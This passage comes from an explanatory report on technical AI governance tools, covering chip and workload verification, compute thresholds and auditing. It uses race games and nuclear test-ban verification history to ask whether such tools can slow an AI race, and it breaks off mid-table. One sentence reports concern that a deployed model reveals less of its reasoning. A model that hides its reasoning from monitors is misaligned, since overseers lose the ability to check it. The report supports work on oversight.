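# Technical AI governance tools and structural risk: what verification, compute accounting, agent identity and auditing can do, and whether AI developers should build them

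## Structural risk and technical AI governance

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. The usual example is a race in which each AI developer cuts back on safety because it expects its rivals to do so. Technical AI governance is engineering that helps people make and enforce decisions about AI. It includes methods for checking what a data centre's chips have run, and for letting outsiders test a model without giving them a copy of it.

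Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in 2025 that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, and left them out of its technical safety plan. But an institution meant to keep companies from racing needs a way to know what they are doing, and engineers at a company like DeepMind could build the tools for that. It remains an open question how much these tools would achieve and whether developers are the right people to build them.

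People at DeepMind have since asked for such institutions. In July 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an AI standards body (Deutscher 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The United States would lead it (TechNews 科技新報 2026, *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構*), and it would test the most capable new models for threats to national security. In September the company opened an institute to debate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which DeepMind defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). One of the institute's first essays is by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2025 safety plan. They see a worrying decline in how much of its reasoning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reveals (凤凰网 2026, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*). They argue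 that competition can weaken a company's motive to be transparent, and that regulation can help.

### What makes a risk structural

The term "structural risk" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain and on a single agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have reduced the risk by behaving better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in situations where changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

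Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still argue about how much this mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways helped to widen a war even though they ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them.

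A technology can change its surroundings, as it did there. AI could do this to nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a defensively minded state would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI systems. The surroundings can also shape the technology. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers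 might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

For cases like these, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions. They say these require a shared understanding of the problem, agreement about which conduct is off limits, technical ways to monitor for breaches, and enough political power to punish them. Three of these requirements are political, but monitoring is at least partly an engineering problem, and technical AI governance can help with it.

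Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structural risk as a perspective, a set of questions to ask about any risk. Later writers often treated it as a category, but according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on their article, such a category would have vague boundaries. Blame is one source of the vagueness. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. The Uber crash is hard to classify by that standard, because somebody switched off the brake.

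### What Google DeepMind left out, and why

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, defines structural risk more narrowly. It concerns severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and groups the risks into four areas: misuse; misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing it; and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This report uses "structural risk" in this sense from here on.

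In a fuller passage, Shah and colleagues add that no human or AI intends these harms, and that the causes develop over a long enough period to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. Their examples include people losing their sense of achievement as machines take over their work, humans gradually losing control as AI systems take on political and economic roles, and attacks between states becoming easier to deny. The point about time applies poorly to a race between developers. Shah and colleagues themselves find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and new institutions can easily take longer than that to set up.

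Google DeepMind (2025) said the paper focuses more deeply on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, should keep severe harm from them unlikely. They set structural risks aside for two different reasons. Each structural risk often needs its own approach, so one technical programme will not cover them. Structural risks are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. Neither reason implies that these risks are small, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples may fall short of severe harm.

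Shah and colleagues discuss race dynamics separately, in a short passage on governance. They write that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish very much. They put this out of scope too, because it needs wider engagement from society and their paper is about DeepMind's own approach, but they call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Even their plan against misuse depends on governance, because if only one company guards its models, an attacker can switch to a competitor's.

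Although the paper excludes structural risks, Shah and colleagues say much of its technical work will also be relevant to them. In their example, once alignment lets developers train a model towards any target they choose, a regulator can set requirements in loose, human terms and expect models to meet them. This would help by making a rule possible to obey, but a regulator or rival company would still need a way to find out whether anyone had obeyed it.

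### Technical AI governance

The standard survey of the field is *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025). It defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, and technical AI governance as the technical analysis and tools that support it. The term has remained in use, and *Position* (2026), which argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governments now ask for, places itself within the same programme.

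Reuel and colleagues arrange the field as a grid of four targets and six capacities. The targets are the parts of AI that governance can act on: data, compute (the processing used to train or run AI models), models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of AI systems in the world). The capacities are what people governing AI need to be able to do.

| Capacity | What it means | An example |
|---|---|---|
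| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects on society | Testers try to make a model misbehave before its release |
| Access | Letting outsiders work with systems and data | An auditor tests a model without ever holding a readable copy of its weights, the numbers it learned in training |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | An auditor confirms or refutes a developer's claim that it trained a given model on a given dataset |
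| Security | Protecting systems from theft, misuse and tampering | A chip's casing carries an electric current, and breaking the casing triggers the deletion of secrets stored inside |
| Operationalization | Turning goals into technical requirements | A government that wants to watch the largest models sets an amount of training compute above which developers must report |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and what it does | The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, keeps a database of news reports about AI incidents |

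Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets, while the other capacities apply to each target separately. The survey covers these combinations with 101 sample research questions. Verification matters most for races. It includes checking where a chip is, what it has been computing, whether the model in use is the one an auditor examined, and whether a picture or text came from an AI system.

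The survey lists three uses for technical AI governance work. It can identify where governance is needed, for example by showing that progress in AI video could make fakes more convincing. It can inform a choice between policies, for example by showing what registration of models would catch that disclosure would miss. It can also make the policies themselves work better. For example, better methods for testing a model from the outside would let third parties audit more thoroughly, which would make a safety requirement easier to enforce.

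Reuel and colleagues note that many of these tools are hypothetical, and they don't claim that all of them can work. They also say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Some of the tools could do harm. For example, a mechanism that reports what advanced chips are doing might reveal a secret training run, but it might also help a government spy on people using those chips for legitimate purposes. The paper also warns against techno-solutionism, the habit of relying only on technical fixes for problems that are often about values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems.

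The survey also excludes technical work that directly improves the performance, safety or robustness of AI systems, except where that work supports governance. On this definition, a tool such as a method for proving to a rival what a data centre has computed falls outside ordinary safety research, because it does not directly make any AI system safer. It also falls outside the DeepMind agenda because of the risks that agenda covers.

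The boundary between technical AI governance and AI safety depends more on the purpose of the work than on the technique. Reuel and colleagues admit that their chapter on security comes close to AI safety, and the same secure hardware that protects a model's weights from theft might also provide evidence of which program a chip has run. Protecting weights is already part of DeepMind's plan. AI companies therefore already have some of the skills needed for governance tools, in teams that work on something else.

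### Provers, verifiers and workloads

Most of these instruments involve a prover, who makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and a verifier, who checks the evidence. In one problem the survey describes, the prover is a developer who wants to show that a particular set of weights resulted from training on a particular dataset. An existing protocol does this for language models, but it requires the prover to disclose the training data, weights and code to the verifier, and it can still miss a small amount of harmful data added to the set. Much of the research in this area tries to reduce what the prover must disclose, so that the verifier learns little beyond whether the claim is true.

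Compute attracts particular attention because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it in ways they cannot with data or a model's abilities. The paper also finds that policies that rely on compute controls tend to assume, without showing, that those controls are technically feasible.

Engineers measure compute in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chip-hours, and can convert between the two using the chip's speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach that threshold, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months. The count is a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform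 a larger one.

A workload is a job running on chips, such as training a model, inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), or something unrelated to AI, like a climate simulation. Cloud companies already collect general data on their customers' workloads, and Reuel and colleagues ask whether that data could show which kind of job is running without exposing its contents. A customer could disguise a job by adding noise to its pattern or splitting it across several accounts. Early proposals focused on large training runs, but there is now separate research on inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), for example, examines which ways of governing inference are feasible.

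### Four questions to ask of any tool

Governance tools are easy to oversell because a technical result can be sound and still do little to solve the social problem that prompted it. Four questions help to assess how much a given tool would contribute.

1. What exactly does the tool prove? A developer may show that a dataset contains nothing harmful. That does not establish that the developer trained its model on that dataset, and the second claim is the one a regulator cares about.

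2. To whom does it prove it? A company might open its data, weights and code to a regulator that it trusts to keep secrets. It would hardly do so for a competitor or a foreign government, so evidence that satisfies one verifier may never reach another.

3. Who built it? Verification is meant to establish a claim without trust in the party making it. If the prover also designed the instrument, the verifier needs some independent way to inspect the instrument, or the trust comes back in.

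4. Which social mechanism does it change? Suppose two companies both want to slow down, and neither does because it cannot tell whether the other has. A reliable check on what each is training alters that situation. If one of them simply wants to win, the same check tells its rival how far behind it is.

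## When a verified claim can slow a race

Checking a rival's claim can change what a developer does in two ways. It can persuade the developer that the rival is holding back, or it can make secret racing not worth trying. Two small games show when each works. In both, two AI developers choose whether to race or hold back without first seeing each other's choice. The payoffs are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, from profit to avoiding a disaster.

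| What the two developers do | Game one | Game two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other | 5 to the racer, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

### When evidence is enough

The first game is an assurance game. Both developers prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each still has a reason to race because holding back alone is the worst outcome.

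Let p be the probability that one developer assigns to its rival holding back. The developer's expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. At p = 0.5, the developer expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If evidence raises p to 0.9, the expected payoffs become 3.6 and 2.9, and the developer holds back, even though its goals haven't changed and nobody has threatened it.

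Fairly weak evidence can be enough. Suppose a developer starts with a probability p of 0.5 that its rival is restrained, and the rival passes a check that a restrained company always passes and a racing company passes one time in nine. By Bayes' rule, p rises to 0.9. If a racing company would pass half the time, p would still rise to 2/3. To reach 2/3 from a starting p of 0.1, a more suspicious developer needs a check that a racing company would pass at most one time in 18.

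### When a check needs a penalty

Game two changes only the payoff from racing alone, which is now 5. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is higher than the 4p from holding back for every possible p. Even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so reassurance won't change its choice.

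Even a check that catches every racer helps here only if those caught lose something. If inspectors catch a racer with probability q and the penalty is F, the expected penalty for racing is qF. A racer gains 1 by racing against a restrained rival, so qF must be at least 1 to cancel that gain. A 0.25 chance of detection with a penalty of 4 just reaches that level.

If the average penalty is exactly 1, holding back only ties with racing, and only for a developer that is sure its rival will hold back. If every racer faces the penalty, the general condition for holding back is p ≥ 2 − qF. An average penalty of 1.5 therefore requires p to be at least 0.5. This makes the race an assurance game again, and the same check can now also reassure each developer that its rival is holding back. If the average penalty is 2 or more, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A government could impose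 the penalty on companies in its own country, but between states it mostly has to come from the other side's response, such as racing in return.

### Which game AI developers are in

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing, and rejects it. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve even the racer's own interests.

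Some public statements fit the assurance game better. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that JD Vance, the US vice-president, was also doubtful when asked about a pause, because he did not know whether China would pause too.

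Whether a verified claim can slow a race may depend on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose profits rise at rate α with their own capability and fall at rate β with their rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race or pace themselves to avoid getting ahead of safety knowledge. The result depends on two thresholds for the risk of racing, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the first, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between the two, both racing and pacing can be stable. Above the second, pacing is stable and racing by both firms no longer is. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

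This version assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a firm that races in secret for time L builds a lead of (1 − g)L. With g = 0.5, six months of secret racing builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of risk, pacing is stable only if hidden progress is revealed soon enough. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. If the risk is low, no amount of monitoring makes pacing stable. However short the delay, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

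Faster detection can even make cooperation harder. *Racing to Ruin* uses a simpler model in which firms stop for good, and each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. Learning quickly that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it hears the news. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Cutting the average delay below about 2.3 units of time eliminates the equilibrium in which willing firms stop together. Cooperation becomes workable again only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

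### When knowing more makes a race worse

The best-known formal result about information in AI races complicates the case for more transparency. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

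A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its safety level alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

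| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 4 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 23% | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so cutting it may spoil a victory the team would have had anyway. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The winner's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.25, the winner's safety level is 0.25, so its AI has a 75% chance of causing a disaster.

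A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. As μ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls faster than the chance of a close race, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first two columns. In the last column, where enmity and μ are both lower, private knowledge is more dangerous.

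In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise it by adding luck. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and the earlier model is the limiting case in which any lead guarantees victory. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the threshold is 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of victory. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because racers who learn that a race is lopsided have less reason to run it recklessly, and this benefit outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

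Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public and accurate signal that the two countries were close, and it pushed the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had treated as a low priority.

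These results are about knowledge of a rival's capability. They tell us little about knowledge of compliance, because neither model includes an agreement that a team could keep or break. The earlier model does illustrate why the two kinds of knowledge differ. Suppose two teams with enmity 0.5 know each other's capabilities, one is 0.25 ahead, and both promise total safety. If they keep the promise, the stronger team still wins, nobody risks a disaster, and both do better than they would by racing. But the weaker team's payoff is 0.5 if it complies and almost 0.75 if it secretly cuts its safety level just enough to win. For the agreement to hold, the teams therefore need a way to check safety levels, which need not reveal anyone's capability.

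The two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate when an agreement limits capability itself, because passing the check shows that a rival is below the limit, though this reveals much less than the rival's exact position. Hiding everything has drawbacks too, because, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

Checks on conduct also affect how much ordinary safety research reduces risk. In a 2025 talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager argued that when researchers find a way to make systems safer at every level of performance, competitors may respond by taking more risk to gain performance. If each could verify that the others were not doing this, they might keep the gain in safety.

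### How much an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to limit weapons when arming costs them all so much. They think fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state that wants to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. But inspectors may learn other things too. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also show how to attack the base.

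In their model, the inspected state must be open enough that secret arming would probably be detected before it paid off, but not so open that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons of its own, than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both conditions, there is no deal. If openness put the inspected state at no military disadvantage, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

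Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. On their reading, it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Negotiators faced the same problem over nuclear weapons, and they developed some of the verification methods in the nuclear treaties to deal with it.

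Coe and Vaynman expect the tradeoff to be worst where the restricted activity resembles civilian work and takes place close to other secrets. AI meets both conditions. The same chips can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical traces for a visiting inspector to find. The data centre may also hold model weights and customers' data.

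Technology that reveals less during inspections could make more agreements possible. Suppose one side will only sign a deal with at least a 60% chance of detecting a breach, but ordinary inspections reveal too much for the other side once that chance passes 40%, so they can't agree. If a new method reveals half as much for the same chance of detection, the inspected side can accept up to 80%, and any level from 60% to 80% suits both sides.

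*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that software can protect private data during an inspection better than human inspectors can, because they remember what they see. Both sides can examine a program before it runs on the data and confirm that it will report only the agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated such an exchange, in which each side also kept its data private. The inspecting side may need that protection too, because a test for dangerous biological knowledge can itself contain such knowledge.

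The demonstration relied on hardware that can keep a computation secret from outsiders. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against trusting it with state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Rival states that want to check each other's chips and workloads therefore need stronger protection, and the inspected state must trust that protection before it will allow the checks.

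### Is verification the bottleneck?

Sceptics think better tools address the wrong problem. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to upset it, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, adds that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In terms of game two, detection may work well while the penalty for violations stays close to zero.

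Others blame domestic politics. A Cold War-era article from Harvard's Belfer Center concluded from 25 years of negotiations that domestic obstacles regularly defeated agreements that were otherwise possible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* applies the argument to AI. It holds that inspectors with access to digital records, staff and hardware could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. The obstacle, it argues, is that governments have not decided to send them.

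One argument for verification is that states rarely negotiate over what they cannot check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), on which Harack's article builds, says that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that domestic hawks are hard to win over because the other state refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. The inspections AI Frontiers describes are also the kind that reveal the most to inspectors, so a government might refuse them even if it wanted a slowdown.

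The nuclear test-ban talks give some support to both camps. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the treaty left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks. That fits the view that verification limits what states will sign. But how much uncertainty each government would accept was a political judgement that seismologists could not make for it.

The sceptics' case is strongest where one side believes it can win, or thinks the danger too small to justify slowing down, because better tools would change little there. It is weaker where both sides would prefer to slow down but neither trusts the other, and several AI companies now say they are in this position. When Amodei called for slower frontier development in September 2026, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A company risks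 very little by promising to slow down if everyone else does, as long as nobody can check. If a company refused a reliable check that revealed almost nothing beyond whether it had slowed down, that would be fairly good evidence that the sceptics are right about that company.

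## Nuclear weapons laboratories that built treaty verification

The United States turned to the laboratories that designed its nuclear weapons for help detecting other countries' secret nuclear tests. Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, and Sandia, which engineers the parts of a weapon around its nuclear core, have worked on treaty verification since around 1960. They are an obvious precedent for asking AI developers to build the tools that would limit AI.

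### Vela and the 1963 test ban

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The National Security Archive describes monitoring as a key issue because detection raised so many technical problems. One was detecting tests in space. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from a nuclear explosion there cannot get through the atmosphere to detectors on the ground. Technical advisers to the negotiators proposed putting the detectors on satellites, according to *VELA*, a history of the programme that resulted.

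The United States started Vela in 1959, four years before there was a treaty to verify, according to Sandia Lab News (2023). The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran nuclear weapons development, sponsored it jointly with ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Los Alamos took on the sensors because it knew best how a nuclear explosion registers on instruments. It worked closely with Sandia, and the programme had to shrink rooms full of equipment to a few hundred pounds, according to Sandia National Laboratories. A private contractor built the spacecraft, according to the U.S. Space Force.

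The first two satellites reached orbit on 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty took effect. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. By 1984 the programme had launched twelve satellites and recorded data from about 40 events.

The satellites could detect a signal that looked like a nuclear explosion, but people still had to decide what it was and who was responsible. The best-known case is the "Vela incident" of 1979. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the evidence is still mixed on whether a country broke the treaty that year.

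In the Vela programme, the laboratories worked for the verifier. Their own government would have suffered if the sensors had missed a Soviet test, so the laboratories had good reason to make them work. An AI company that designs a check on its own data centres, by contrast, may gain if the check misses something.

### The dispute over muffled explosions

Underground tests were harder to detect, and some weapons scientists argued that a ban on them could not be enforced. The system under discussion could monitor underground explosions down to between 5 and 20 kilotons, according to Engineering and Science, a magazine of the California Institute of Technology. The bombs dropped on Japan were about 20 kilotons. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter argued that a country could hide much larger tests by setting them off in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock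 around it. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, so the seismic waves are much weaker.

Experiments with conventional explosives in salt supported this theory. A tightly packed charge gave a signal about 120 times as strong as the same charge in a suitable cavity. If the signal grows roughly in line with the size of the explosion, a 100-kiloton test muffled that well would look like a test of less than one kiloton. Latter wrote that the Geneva system would not even detect such a test, in a passage quoted in the Isegoria blog post *Decoupling is not a worry for anything but a very small explosion* (2019). Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar also quoted there, says people who wanted to keep testing rallied around the theory.

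Edward Teller, who then led the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, was a prominent opponent of a test ban. In a later interview, *A ban on testing*, he said he had doubts about limiting tests because they produced knowledge that should not be given up. While Los Alamos was developing sensors to detect secret tests, it and Livermore were also studying how to conceal explosions. The Atomic Energy Commission asked both laboratories to look into the cost of holes big enough for tests of 20 to 100 kilotons.

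It was legitimate for the laboratories to study both verification and evasion. A verifier has to know how someone might cheat, and the muffling effect was real. But the laboratories needed tests to develop weapons, so they had an interest in making a ban look unenforceable. Outsiders could not easily judge how much weight the objection deserved, because many of the experts shared that interest.

James Killian, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, suggested a good way to handle this in a memo to his successor (*Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*). He proposed that the United States disclose the whole theory at Geneva, including its uncertainties, and then seek an agreement to run experiments. Soviet scientists could then have examined the objection themselves.

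The talks broke down anyway, first over whether inspectors could visit suspicious sites and then over how many visits to allow. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so the United States could continue developing weapons by testing underground, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* notes. The laboratories therefore helped verify a treaty that did not stop their main work, and it is hard to know how they would have behaved if it had.

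### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. This meant verifiers had to measure an explosion's size, or yield, as well as detect it. According to the *Science* article *Test ban compliance*, the negotiators relied on seismology. The strength of the seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the yield, so seismologists have to calibrate their estimates for each test site.

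The Reagan administration thought seismic estimates of yield were not accurate enough, though earlier US administrations had accepted them, and it pressed for a hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb. As *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains, the shock wave starts out faster when the yield is larger. In the American version, called CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the far end, and electrical pulses sent along it show how fast it is getting shorter, which lets scientists work out the yield. The drawback is that the country conducting the test has to let foreign technicians and their equipment close to it.

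In 1987 both governments asked senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to help settle the argument, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They agreed to explode one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, with scientists from both countries measuring each explosion. The tests took place in August and September 1988. On the day of the Soviet test, the White House said the tests had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty came into force in 1990.

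The seismologists Sykes and Ekstrom also used the experiment. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989), they calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic waves alone, using existing calibration curves. They worked at universities, so the laboratories had no monopoly on expertise, at least in seismology. The experiment also helped build trust in the instruments, since each side could watch the other's methods being used on its own bomb.

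### How to check a warhead without seeing inside it

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. To verify a treaty that limited stored warheads or required states to dismantle them, inspectors would need to check the warheads themselves. If a host country presents a sealed container and says it holds a warhead, inspectors can't open it without learning how to build the weapon. But if they take the country's word, the container might hold scrap metal while the real warhead is elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* concludes that absolute confirmation is impossible for this reason, and that verifiers must accept some uncertainty.

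Inspectors can instead measure the radiation coming out of the container, but detailed measurements also reveal the design. Engineers therefore proposed an information barrier, a system that takes the full measurement, analyses it out of sight and shows only a green light for yes or a red light for no.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea ran the agency's office for it. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, the parties looked for an instrument that could measure freely without picking up any secrets. They found none, and settled on checking a few unclassified properties, or attributes, behind an information barrier:

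- whether the container held plutonium;
- whether it was weapons-grade, meaning at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240;
- whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

A pass meant that the container held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not necessarily a warhead. The parties had considered verifying the presence of a warhead too, but decided against it because it raised far greater security concerns. The weaker claim was enough for their purpose, which was to keep plutonium from ever going back into weapons.

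Attribute checks are also fairly easy to cheat. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms and a component contains 4, the host can remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. Template matching is stricter. Inspectors first accept one object as a genuine warhead, perhaps because they picked it themselves from a deployed missile, and then compare its radiation with that of every other object. This can catch missing material and distinguish between types of warhead, but it requires much more sensitive measurements.

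Both methods usually depend on an information barrier, which each side has its own reasons to distrust. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) lists three requirements for any inspection system. The host must be sure that the machine leaks no secrets (certification). The inspector must be sure that the green light can be trusted (authentication). Both must be confident that the system will very probably accept a genuine warhead and reject a fake, even if the host tries to deceive it. The machine probably stays with the host between inspections, so the host could tamper with it. Every extra chip and line of code makes certification and authentication harder.

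### A neutron test that hides the measurement

Glaser, a nuclear scientist at Princeton, came across a possible solution in computer science called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He worked with the computer scientist Barak and the physicist Goldston to design a physical version for warheads, which they published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

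The inspector aims a beam of neutrons at the object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Normally these counts would form an image of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the count that a genuine warhead would leave missing. Suppose both sides agree that every detector should finish at 1,000. With invented numbers and three detectors, the test works like this:

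| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count loaded in advance | 700 | 350 | 550 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 300 | 650 | 450 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Added by a fake | 300 | 900 | 450 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,000** | **1,250** | **1,000** |

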